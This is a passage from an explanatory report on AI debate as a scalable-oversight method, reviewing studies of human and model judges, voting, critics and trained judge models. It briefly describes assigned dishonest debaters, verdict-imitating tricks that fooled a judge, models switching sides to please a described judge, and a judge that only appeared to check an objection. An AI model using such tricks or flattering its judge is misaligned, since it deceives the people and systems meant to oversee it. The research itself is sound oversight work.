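The study's evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. After the session, 57.6% of the debate group and 48.8% of the consultancy group were right, a difference of 8.9 points with a standard error of 7.6 (p ≈ 0.24). Including all 324 debate readers lowers the p-value to about 0.11. Debate improved accuracy and consultancy did not, but with only 80 people in the consultancy group, the direct comparison is inconclusive.

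### Does the correction carry over to related claims?

If a debate changes someone's general picture of a topic, it should also help them judge claims the debaters never mentioned. To test this, Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements and then answer a question about a different pair on the same topic. For example, someone who had read a debate about US policy towards supersonic aircraft might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

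After the debate, 58.4% chose the true statement, compared with 50.6% who had been right about the first pair beforehand. The researchers' confidence interval for the later figure was 49% to 67%, so the result could still be chance. They took the similar accuracy in the ordinary debate condition as a sign that the benefit transfers. The two conditions differed by 0.8 points, but the interval for that difference ran from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, which is wide enough to be consistent with a complete loss of the benefit.

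The design also made transfer easier than it often is, because every debater had to argue from a general belief that bore directly on the later question. A reader persuaded that supersonic airliners had existed could work out the answer about the accident. By contrast, a reader who learns that most COVID-19 patients develop antibodies can infer almost nothing about cloth masks.

### Confidence as a signal

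An overseer could act only on the confident verdicts. Carro and colleagues tested this on the judges from the debate and human discussion conditions together. Accuracy was 61.3% among all of these judges, 74.0% among those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, and 75.0% among those with at least 85.

The last filter kept only 27.6% of the verdicts, or about 60, and 45 of those (75.0%) were right. The 95% interval is roughly 63% to 84%, so confident verdicts were probably more accurate than average ones. If a confidence of 85 means an 85% chance of being right, these judges were overconfident by at least 10 points. But the scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so some judges may not have been thinking of probabilities.

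This fits the COVID-19 results better than it might seem to, because confident judges can be right more often than hesitant ones and still lose points on the Brier score. An overseer could correct for the overconfidence by treating every confidence rating of 85 as a 75. That wouldn't help with the other 72% of verdicts, which someone would have to check in another way or leave undecided.

### Voting and discussion

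Human accuracy in the study was highest when Carro and colleagues grouped the existing judges' verdicts. With a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both increases had a p-value of 0.028 after correction.

The percentages fit 72 groups, which would be about three people each. A gain of almost 20 points sounds as though groups learn more from debates than individuals do, but simple arithmetic produces nearly the same figure. If three judges are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

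3p² − 2p³

Individually, these judges were right 47.5% of the time before the debate and 60.7% after it. The formula converts those figures into group accuracies of 46% and 66%. Voting moves accuracy further from 50% in either direction, so an individual gain of 13 points becomes a group gain of almost 20, even though voting made the judges slightly less accurate before the debate, when most of them were wrong.

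This is a serious limitation on disputed subjects. If a debate failed to correct a misconception shared by most judges, leaving individual judges only 40% accurate on a claim, a majority vote of three would be right 35% of the time. Adding more judges would lower accuracy further. A developer can't tell from the votes alone whether the majority is correct.

Weighting votes by confidence produced the right answer in only two more groups than a simple majority did. The interval around 65.3% runs from about 54% to 75%, which includes the 60.7% that individuals reached alone, so this experiment can't show that the best voting rule beats a single judge.

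Talking about the debate didn't help. In the human discussions, two to four people met with a neutral coordinator for 3 to 10 minutes. Reading the debate had raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, and after the discussion their correct verdicts went from 80 to 79. In the other discussion condition, each person talked with two AI models, one arguing for each statement. This was roughly a second, shorter debate, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a gain of three verdicts.

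The participants met for only ten minutes, and none had new evidence to bring. A jury of experts with access to the sources might behave differently. But for ordinary readers of the same transcript, the results favour collecting separate verdicts, which is also cheaper than arranging a meeting.

### Readers with no view

Many people who might use debate would have no opinion about the claim, and neither study provides much evidence about them. Rahman and colleagues chose judges because they had clear views, and Carro and colleagues classified every participant as holding either true or false general beliefs. Participants in both studies had to choose an answer at the start, so anyone with no idea had to guess.

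The nearest evidence comes from the study of unfamiliar topics, where people who were less sure of their first answer improved by about 4 or 5 points more than people who were surer. That makes sense, because they were less committed to it. But the difference wasn't statistically significant at any cut-off the researchers used to separate the two groups, so the evidence is only suggestive.

For a reader with no view, the judges' results should be compared with guessing, which is right half the time. The 92 judges in the main debate condition didn't clearly do better than that, but the wider group of 324 did, by about 9 points. The COVID-19 judges reached 70.1%, but they started at 63.2%, and we can't know how much of that initial knowledge an uninformed reader would lack. If such a reader gained as much as the judges in these two studies, they would reach between 57% and 60%.

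People with no belief about a claim might gain less from a debate than people with a false belief, because they have no specific mistake for a debater to expose. Their verdict then depends on whether the honest debater is more convincing than the dishonest one. A reader might also sensibly conclude that the debate hasn't settled the matter, but neither study let readers give that as their verdict.

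### How well each benefit holds up

Several experiments support the idea that debate protects judges against a wrong adviser. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both of these studies, and Michael and colleagues had found a similar gap of 10 points with human debaters. The way the researchers picked the debate judges weakens the COVID-19 result, and the later result is too small to be convincing on its own, but it would be a little surprising if all three favored debate by chance.

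The value of this protection depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Suppose the COVID-19 judges were right 80% of the time with a truthful adviser and 40% of the time with a misleading one, which would average to the observed 60%. An adviser who told the truth more than about three-quarters of the time would then serve them better than a debate did. Many people would say that current AI systems are already more reliable than that on ordinary factual questions, but nobody knows whether they are on the questions that scalable oversight is meant for.

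The evidence that debate corrects errors is reasonably good, because it compares the same judges' verdicts before and after a debate. Consultancy judges also answered twice and didn't improve, so a second chance to answer doesn't explain the gains. But the effect is small. Debates corrected a net 31 of 165 wrong verdicts in the COVID-19 study and 33 of 167 in the study of unfamiliar topics, or about one in five in each.

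The evidence is weakest for the idea that people learn the truth from a debate. After reading a debate, the judges were still wrong about 30% of the COVID-19 claims and 41% of the claims about unfamiliar topics. These claims had known answers and, at least for COVID-19, the honest debater had plenty of accurate sources to cite.

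## When does debate help a machine judge?

Debates affect machine judges much less predictably than they affect people. Rahman and colleagues repeated their COVID-19 experiment with language models imitating the original human judges. After a debate, the models were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people. Carro and colleagues got very mixed results with models as judges. After reading a debate, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though a fall of that size could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than random guessing.

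The two studies conflict partly because they made different comparisons. The rest of the disagreement may depend on what the debaters know, how well they spot errors, whether they believe what they say, and whether the judge can check it.

### After a debate, or because of it?

Rahman and colleagues built each judge by giving GPT-4o a description of one participant in their human study, including age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. These judges were 78.5% accurate when the debaters also had the description and 77.3% accurate when they didn't. GPT-4o scored 69.8% without a description, and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.7%.

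Every kind of judge did better after debate than after consultancy. The gap was widest for Qwen, at 19 points, and its accuracy after consultancy was about 52%. A judge that always accepted its adviser's answer would score 50%, because the adviser defended the wrong answer half the time. So the 19 points may mainly reflect how readily Qwen accepted a lone adviser's answer. To know whether debate improved Qwen's judgment, we would have to compare its verdicts after the debate with the answers it would have given before it.

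The personas made GPT-4o more accurate after debates, but not noticeably more like the people it was imitating. Its verdict matched the person's in 66.1% of cases. Two judges who are right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time would agree in about

0.785 × 0.701 + 0.215 × 0.299 = 61%

of cases even if their mistakes were unrelated. Without a persona, GPT-4o matched people's verdicts 67.9% of the time, when unrelated mistakes would give only 58%. Personas did raise agreement after consultancies, from 52.2% to 64.7%.

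Carro and colleagues used the same debaters as in their human study and compared each judge with itself before and after the debate. These are the results for judges with no assigned beliefs:

| Judge | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
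| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Two other small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also lost accuracy, but not significantly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which may respond differently.

Only GPT-5.2 clearly gained from debate, and the evidence for that is fairly thin. Its percentages are consistent with a rise from 168 to 179 correct verdicts out of 198. The researchers had only 100 pairs of statements and showed each debate in two orders, so the 11 extra correct verdicts come from fewer separate claims than the total suggests. Claude Sonnet 4 also lost about 8 points after consultancy, so both kinds of argument seem to have made it a worse judge.

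GPT-4o was a judge in both studies. Debate barely changed its accuracy in one and beat consultancy in the other. These results are consistent because a consultant can mislead the judge, so debate can beat consultancy even when it doesn't help the judge.

Carro and colleagues also told some judges to hold a false general belief about the topic. Under this instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 3.5% of the time before the debate and 20.2% afterwards. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, although it was the model that had clearly gained from debate without an assigned belief. The judges had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons. Some of the difference between the models therefore probably comes from how they handle conflicting instructions.

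### Evidence the judge lacks

Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported the clearest early gains for machine judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Like the NYU group, they asked questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Model judges answered 48% of the questions correctly without help and 76% after a debate. The debaters quoted the story, so the debate gave the judge information it had no other way to get.

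Later in 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. In many of these, the judge could see everything the debaters could. Debate still beat consultancy, but it didn't consistently beat a judge that answered the question on its own. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Kenton and colleagues suggested that judging a debate may be unfamiliar to models trained to answer questions directly.

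Carro and colleagues explain their own results in a similar way. The facts behind their true statements were probably in the judges' training data, so the debate had little to add. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a judge is right with probability a before the debate, and the debate corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share h of its right ones. Its accuracy changes by

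c(1 − a) − ha

If debate corrects 40% of a judge's wrong answers and makes 5% of its right answers wrong, a judge that starts at 50% accuracy gains 17.5 percentage points. At the same rates, a judge that starts at 85% gains less than 2 points, and one that starts at 93% loses almost 2, because a more accurate judge has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that debate can change.

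This explains why the strongest judges gained so little, but not why Gemma fell by almost 25 points. Gemma started at 72.3%, so it had plenty of room to improve. To fall that far, it must have changed at least a third of its correct answers.

Debate should help most with factual claims when the debaters can bring evidence the judge doesn't already know. The two studies loosely fit this prediction. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters web sources that the judge couldn't open, while Carro and colleagues gave theirs no sources that the judge lacked. But neither study varied what the debaters knew while keeping everything else the same. A better test would use claims about events after the judge's training ended and run each debate with and without sources.

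### A critic that beats the judge

A debater may notice an error that the judge would miss, even when the judge can see everything. *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal gives a plain account of experiments on this from May 2026, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* contains the full results.

In one debate protocol, a strong model called the proposer writes a solution to a problem and defends it. A critic, another copy of the same model, decides for itself whether the solution is correct and argues for that view. A weaker judge then accepts or rejects the solution. The baseline, open consultancy, has the same proposer but no critic.

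The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles. The researchers could establish the ground truth by testing the programs and comparing the puzzle solutions with the correct grids.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for favouring one verdict. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", the F1 score is

2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

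and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts all of them has an accuracy of 75%, but its F1 is 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43. If a second judge accepts 65 of the correct solutions and rejects 15 of the incorrect ones, its accuracy is just 5 points higher, at 80%, but its macro-F1 is 0.73.

The researchers tested five pairs of models. The last two columns of the table give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself instead of relying on what the debaters said.

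| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checks in consultancy | Judge checks in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

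The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two changes are not. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B and its judge shrank to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt. The original prompt told the judge to be sceptical, so it rejected too many correct solutions in consultancy, which made debate look better by comparison. Elasky and colleagues consider the smaller figure more reliable.

Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct solutions as before. This is useful for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to produce more like it, whereas failing to reward a correct one mostly just slows learning.

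Only three of the five pairs improved, and the results matched whether the critic could classify solutions better than the judge could alone. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was slightly worse than the judge for gpt-oss and 0.7 points better for Qwen, so those judges had little to gain from believing the critic. All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this ability doesn't explain why some pairs improved and others didn't.

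### Checking an objection or repeating it

The same two judges also checked less when a critic took part. One programming task asked for a tree, a branching structure of n points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was below n. The smallest possible total is actually 2n − 1, because the root's subtree contains all n points and each of the other n − 1 points has a subtree of at least one. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, found no problem and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a case where the program would fail. The judge recalculated the minimum, found that three points can't total less than 5, and rejected the program.

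In another debate, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output when n was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, had the right information but only appeared to check it. Its table of checks included a special rule for n = 0 that the program didn't have, and it dismissed the objection with high confidence.

The judges that benefited from debate ended up within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so they did about as well as if they had simply adopted the critic's opinion. That is fine when the critic is trying to be right, as it was here, but the result doesn't show how these judges would do with a critic that was trying to mislead them. The high rates of checking are somewhat reassuring, although a judge may still check only what the critic has pointed out.

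Rebuttals made no measurable difference. When the three judges that had gained from debate saw only the solution and the critic's first statement, they gave the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. One independent criticism was therefore as useful as a full debate and took less computation. Rebuttals might still matter when developers use debates to train the debaters, which this experiment didn't include.

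Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule. Three of the five improved, and a property unrelated to debate would have a 1 in 10 chance of ranking those three highest, since there are ten ways to choose three pairs from five. With four independent properties of this kind, the chance that at least one would do so is about one in three. Elasky and colleagues considered several explanations and describe theirs as a hypothesis. They also can't separate the effect of the critic's lead from that of the judge's habit of checking, because both were missing in the same two pairs.

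None of this work was on factual claims. Code suits the method unusually well because a judge can check a critic's objection by tracing the program by hand. But if a critic objects that a medical study recruited unusual patients, the judge needs the study and perhaps some knowledge of medicine to check the objection.

### A few checks can be worse than none

Surprisingly, a small experiment in 2026 found that a judge that could look up some of the facts did worse than one that couldn't look up any. The experiment used 106 questions about three invented worlds, so that no judge could have learned the answers in training. Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B debated each question with access to a full description of the world. The judge couldn't see this description, but it could use another model to check whether particular statements were in it.

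| Questions the judge could ask | Wrong side wins, 70B judge | Wrong side wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

All but the last row are based on 318 debates per judge. For the larger judge, one question raised the number of wrong verdicts from 6 to 28, which is unlikely to be chance. For the smaller judge, the rise from 59 to 68 with one question could easily be chance, but the rise to 83 with two probably isn't. Only 39 debates allowed 20 questions, and a judge with the larger judge's original 1.9% error rate would get all 39 right almost half the time. So there is no evidence yet that asking many questions is better than asking none.

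The larger judge's most common mistake was to ask about a statement that was only nearly right. In one debate it asked whether a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description included the payment but didn't mention whether there had been a dispute. The model answering the question should have replied that the text didn't address this, but it answered no, and the judge lost confidence in the honest debater. The smaller judge tended to ask about something true but irrelevant from the dishonest debater's speech and, when it was confirmed, conclude that the dishonest debater was right.

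Both mistakes could happen on real claims. In the antibody debate, a judge who confirmed Debater B's World Health Organization warning would have learned nothing about whether patients make antibodies. But the size of the effect may be different on real claims. The larger judge was right 98% of the time without any checks, which suggests the wrong side was unusually easy to spot in these debates.

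*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026) also suggests that the quality of the checking matters more than who argues. The paper tests a procedure called a Tribunal on 300 real claims. Two models propose findings for or against the claim, each with a quotation from the supplied evidence. Software confirms that the quotation is genuine. A third model, the auditor, then decides what the quotation establishes, without knowing which side it was meant to support. Fixed rules turn the accepted findings into a verdict. If the auditor accepts none, there is no verdict.

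Replacing the auditor with a larger or smaller model changed whether the result was correct on about 20% of the claims. Replacing the models that proposed the findings changed it on 8% to 10%, about as much as a single judge's results varied when the researchers shuffled the evidence and took a majority vote. But a larger auditor wasn't more reliable. When the Tribunal reached a verdict, it was right 77% to 81% of the time whichever models filled the roles, so genuine quotations don't guarantee a correct conclusion.

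### Do debaters argue better for what they believe?

Most experiments assign each debater a side, so one of them often has to argue against its own view. If models argue more persuasively for what they believe, and most of what they believe is true, the side defending the true answer has an advantage.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested the first part of this on moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They asked four models the same questions several times and in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four won more often when they argued for their own view.

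The judge's own opinions may also explain this. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge tended to pick the same side of a question regardless of who defended it, doing so in 84.5% of its judgments on average. If the judge shared the debaters' opinions, a model arguing for its own view was often arguing for the side the judge already favored. The experiment can't easily distinguish this effect from better arguing.

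A different model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without being told which ones matched the debater's view. It rated the arguments against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant, and they also tended to cite more evidence. So a judge that rewards the best-looking argument could favour the side that matches neither debater's view.

Letting debaters choose their side doesn't guarantee sincerity either. When the researchers described a judge who disagreed with a model's view, the model often defended the judge's side instead. It rarely switched sides when it had no information about the judge. Rahman and colleagues gave some debaters a description of the judge and saw no loss of accuracy, but those debaters couldn't choose a side.

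The 2025 study used questions with no correct answers, so it can't show whether sincerity helps a judge reach the truth. For factual claims, sincerity could help or hurt. A model that has learned a common misconception would be most persuasive when defending it, and if both debaters are copies of that model, neither will argue the true side with much conviction.

### Debate or just more computation?

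A debate uses many more model calls than a single verdict. Using the same number of calls to get repeated verdicts and take a vote might work just as well, but much of the research doesn't include this comparison.

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest gains. GPT-5.2 judged whether proposed answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. A single judge wrongly accepted about 25 of the 137 incorrect answers. In the debate version, five copies of GPT-5.2 with different checking instructions criticised one another for up to five rounds, and the system accepted an answer only if at least three copies supported it. Wrongly accepted answers fell to 3, and wrongly rejected ones fell from about 28 to 21.

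But this took up to 25 calls per answer instead of one, and Cheng and colleagues did not compare it with another way of using 25 calls. Suppose five judges had each voted once, without discussion, and made unrelated mistakes. Each would accept an incorrect answer 18% of the time, so at least three would do so about 4% of the time, which comes to 6 wrongly accepted answers. Voting alone could therefore account for most of the fall from 25 to 3. Copies of one model do share many mistakes, so a real vote would probably do worse. Wrong rejections are a little harder to explain by voting, which would have left about 26 of them. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain to the whole system, including the extra calls.

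Pavlíček and colleagues compared the Tribunal with a single model call and a majority vote of five calls on 300 factual claims. A single call to a small, 9-billion-parameter model gave the right verdict on 186 claims. The vote was right on 196, and the Tribunal, using about as much compute as the vote, was right on 164. The Tribunal did worse mainly because it declined to decide on 132 claims and could almost never return one of the four possible verdicts, that the evidence conflicts. When it overruled the single call only where it reached a verdict, the combination was right on 195 claims, practically the same as the vote.

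Using a judge from the same family with three times as many parameters didn't help in this experiment. It was right on only 156 claims because it answered "not enough information" much more often. All the models were fairly small by current standards and ran with their reasoning mode switched off. The Tribunal isn't a debate in the usual sense, since the two sides never reply to each other. But it is the closest test here of whether adversarial roles are worth using on real factual claims, and they did no better than voting.

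Adding judges doesn't always improve accuracy. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten three-model juries was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, and discussion between judges lowered accuracy in every configuration. The top models made mostly the same mistakes, so they had little to correct in one another. These judges could see the reference answer, which makes their task easier than deciding a factual question without one.

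In Carro and colleagues' panels of judges with assigned beliefs, using seven judges instead of three made no significant difference. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But when panels of seven judges were drawn at random from five different models, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity was responsible.

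Some evidence suggests that a critic adds more than computation. Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent proposers instead of one on two of their pairs. This changed macro-F1 by a statistically insignificant 2 points for Qwen3.5-122B, far less than the critic's contribution under the original prompt, and lowered it by almost 6 points for the weaker Qwen pair. Two proposers use roughly as much computation as a proposer and a critic, but neither is assigned to find the error. The researchers haven't yet run this comparison on the logic puzzles, where two of the three gains occurred.

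### Predicting whether debate will help

A developer with a new set of factual claims could test debate on a sample with known answers before relying on it for the rest. The sample needs to be fairly large. With 300 claims, Pavlíček and colleagues could reliably detect a difference of 7 or 8 points between two methods when only one of the two was right on about a fifth to a quarter of the claims. GPT-5.2's gain of 5.6 points on factual statements would be easy to miss at that size unless debate changed few other verdicts.

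The checks below come from the experiments above. Most have little or no support yet on real factual claims.

| Check | What to measure | Tested on factual claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the judge have room to improve? | Its accuracy before it reads any arguments | Yes, with before-and-after comparisons for eight models, but no study varied the starting point on its own |
| Do the debaters have evidence the judge lacks? | Verdicts after debates with and without the extra sources | Only on questions about stories |
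| Is the critic better than the judge? | How well each classifies the same claims alone | No, only on code and logic |
| Does the judge check objections? | How often it tests an objection instead of repeating it | No, only on code and logic |
| Do the available checks help? | Accuracy with no checks, a few and many | Only on invented worlds |
| Do the debaters believe the true side? | Their answers to reworded questions before they are given a side | No, only on moral and other contested questions |
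| Is debate better than voting at the same cost? | Accuracy with the same computing budget | Yes, in one study of 300 claims, where a related procedure did no better than voting |

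## How is a judge model trained on debate transcripts?

Most of the machine judges described so far worked from instructions alone. Research groups have also trained judges on debates, first about questions on short stories and later about factual claims. DebateCV, a fact-checking system in which a trained model judges debates about real claims, is the closest example to this report's subject.

### From labelled claims to a tested judge

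The developers first need claims with known labels. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, collected 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Each claim has one of four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence, which includes cherry-picking. Even careful labels contain some disagreement. The annotators' agreement on verdicts had a kappa of 0.619, where kappa is

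(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators would agree on half the claims by chance, a kappa of 0.619 means they agreed on about 81%. A judge trained on such labels will learn some of the annotators' mistakes.

The developers set some claims aside for testing before producing any debates. Related claims must all go in the same set, either training or test. If a judge trains on one claim about a vaccine trial and is tested on another about the same trial, it can do well just by relying on what it learned about the trial in training.

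Next, two copies of a debater model argue each claim. If the developers have also trained the debaters, the copies may argue unusually well about claims from their own training, and the judge would train on better debates than it will later evaluate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Beyond Risk Cues* by using cross-fitting. Their system, ScamCourt, judges whether an online video is a scam. They split 5,290 training videos in half, trained a debater on each half, and had each debater argue about the half it hadn't seen. They also included a quarter of the videos without a debate, so that the judge could still give a verdict when it had no transcript. ScamCourt outperformed larger models and fine-tuned versions of the same underlying model.

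Each debate can then provide two training records, one with the speakers in their original order and one with the order reversed. If the honest side spoke first in 60% of the debates, a judge could get 60% of the answers right by always picking the first speaker. With both orders in the data, that strategy is right exactly 50% of the time. Other giveaways, such as timing, need similar care. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches, so the software withheld each speech until both debaters had submitted theirs.

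A record contains the claim, the speeches, marks showing which quotations are genuine, and a target. For the antibody debate, the target could be 1, because the claim is true, or 0.85, the human judge's final confidence. During fine-tuning, the model processes a batch of records, and the training program changes the model's weights slightly to bring its answers closer to the targets.

The credence usually comes from the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. If it gives 0.54 to "Debater A" and 0.36 to "Debater B", with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words, its credence in A's side is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6.

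These credences may still be too extreme. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every credence by a constant T, which the developers choose using claims the judge hasn't trained on. Suppose the judge is right 88% of the time when it gives a credence of 0.95. The log-odds are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the credence and ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99 for the accuracy, so T should be about 2.94/1.99, or 1.5. This T would lower a credence of 0.80 to 0.72. Temperature scaling never changes which side the judge favours, so it can make wrong verdicts less confident but can't correct them.

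The final test should use new claims and new debaters. If the debaters are the same as in training, a high score may only show that the judge has learned their habits.

### The correct answer, the human credence or a mixture

Michael and colleagues suggested three possible targets for training an AI judge: the correct answer, the credence that a human judge gave, or a mixture of the two. If a claim is true and a human judge gave it a credence of 0.6 after reading the debate, the target is 1.0 with the correct answer, 0.6 with the human credence, and 0.8 with an equal mixture.

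A standard way to train towards any of these is to minimise the log loss. For a credence p and a target t, this is

−t ln p − (1 − t) ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p = t. Its slope with respect to the judge's log-odds is p − t, so the gap between credence and target determines the direction and strength of the correction. If the judge currently gives this claim 0.7, the three targets have these effects:

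| Target | Value | Loss at 0.7 | Lowest possible loss | Effect on the credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0 | Pushes it up (gap of 0.3) |
| Human credence | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.67 | Pushes it down (gap of 0.1) |
| Equal mixture | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.50 | Pushes it up (gap of 0.1) |

With enough data, training on correct answers can teach a judge to be calibrated rather than certain of everything. Suppose a judge can't tell ten debates apart, and six of them are about true claims. Its average loss is lowest if it gives all ten a credence of 0.6. With little data, a large model can memorise the records, and it can then lower its loss by moving its credences towards 0 or 1. Another problem is that developers don't have correct answers for claims that nobody has settled.

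Human credences can be collected for any claim on which people can read a debate, and they reflect how convincing the debate was. But a judge model trained on them also learns people's errors. The NYU judges, for example, were overconfident, and were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure. If they had all stated exactly 0.95 in those cases, a judge model trained on their credences would learn to output 0.95, one trained on correct answers would learn to output 0.88, and one trained on an equal mixture of the two would learn to output 0.915.

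Shared misconceptions do more damage. If people give a true claim a credence of 0.3, training on the human target teaches the judge to reject it. The equal mixture gives a target of 0.65, and it can never favour the wrong answer because the correct answer accounts for half of it. A weight of only 0.2 on the correct answer would give a target of 0.44. Computing any mixture requires knowing the correct answer, so mixtures can't be used on unsettled claims either.

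Michael and colleagues saw another possible advantage in training on human credences. A judge built on a model as capable as the debaters may be able to answer many of the questions from memory. If it does so and ignores the debate, its verdicts won't reward better arguments. Memory is less useful for predicting the verdicts of people who didn't know the answer beforehand, but the researchers weren't sure this would be enough to make the judge use the debate.

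### Early judges, trained on short stories

In 2023 researchers at Anthropic trained a judge and a debater at the same time. They used 1,586 questions about stories that the judge couldn't read, each with two possible answers, and kept another 500 for testing. The debater, which started as a fine-tuned version of Claude 2, wrote one speech for each answer without seeing the opposing speech. Software marked whether the quotations in each speech came from the story. The judge learned to predict the correct answer, while the debater's reward for each speech depended on how strongly the judge favoured the answer it defended.

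Training made the judge 4.6 points more accurate on the test questions, but didn't improve a judge that saw no arguments. A strong debater with the wrong answer could often beat a weaker one with the right answer, but this reduced the trained judge's accuracy less than the untrained judge's. When both debaters were equally strong, the judge wasn't clearly more accurate with better debaters.

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael at NYU wanted a judge that was harder to fool. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, their untrained judge, GPT-4-Turbo, agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time. It therefore accepted at least 44% of the wrong answers. Using this judge would have exaggerated the advantage of debate over consultancy, as with Qwen's verdicts on COVID-19 claims.

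Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge model on 851 debates and 760 consultancies from two earlier projects. They trained it to predict the human judge's verdict and confidence in each one, so about 10% of the training verdicts may have been wrong. In some records, the model read only the opening speeches but had to predict what people concluded after three rounds. They thought this was acceptable because earlier experiments had found that the extra rounds didn't make judges more accurate.

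*NYU Debate Training Update* (samarnesen, 2024), an account of the project's early results, reports that training the judge raised its accuracy on debates from 69% to 74% and lowered its Brier score from 0.29 to 0.17. The judge also stopped favouring the lone adviser. Training on human verdicts produced a better-calibrated judge than training on correct answers, probably because the verdicts included a confidence level. This is direct evidence for using human verdicts as training targets, at least with a small dataset. The most accurate credences came from the probability the model assigned to each debater's name, rather than from the percentages it wrote out.

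Training also eliminated the effect of two tricks that had each raised the original judge's error rate by 10 points. In one, the debater on the wrong side began and ended its speech by repeating the question and its own answer. In the other, it ended with a line that imitated the judge's verdict. The team had found these tricks by hand, so this result doesn't show how the judge would respond to tricks it hadn't been shown.

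In the later experiments, the trained judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 68% after consultancies. Its accuracy was 72% when it considered a separate consultancy for each answer and the researchers averaged its credences, and 75% in double consultancy. Most of debate's advantage over an ordinary consultancy therefore came from the judge hearing both sides. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by a further 4 points.

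In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that models still weren't very good at judging or debating, and that improving them would probably take as much human feedback as companies already invest in ordinary chatbots.

### DebateCV: a trained judge for real claims

*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with mistakes that single models make when they check facts. One existing system rejected the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas because it relied on a 2008 figure of 36% and overlooked newer evidence for 52% that it had also retrieved. An opponent arguing for the claim would have had a reason to point out the newer evidence.

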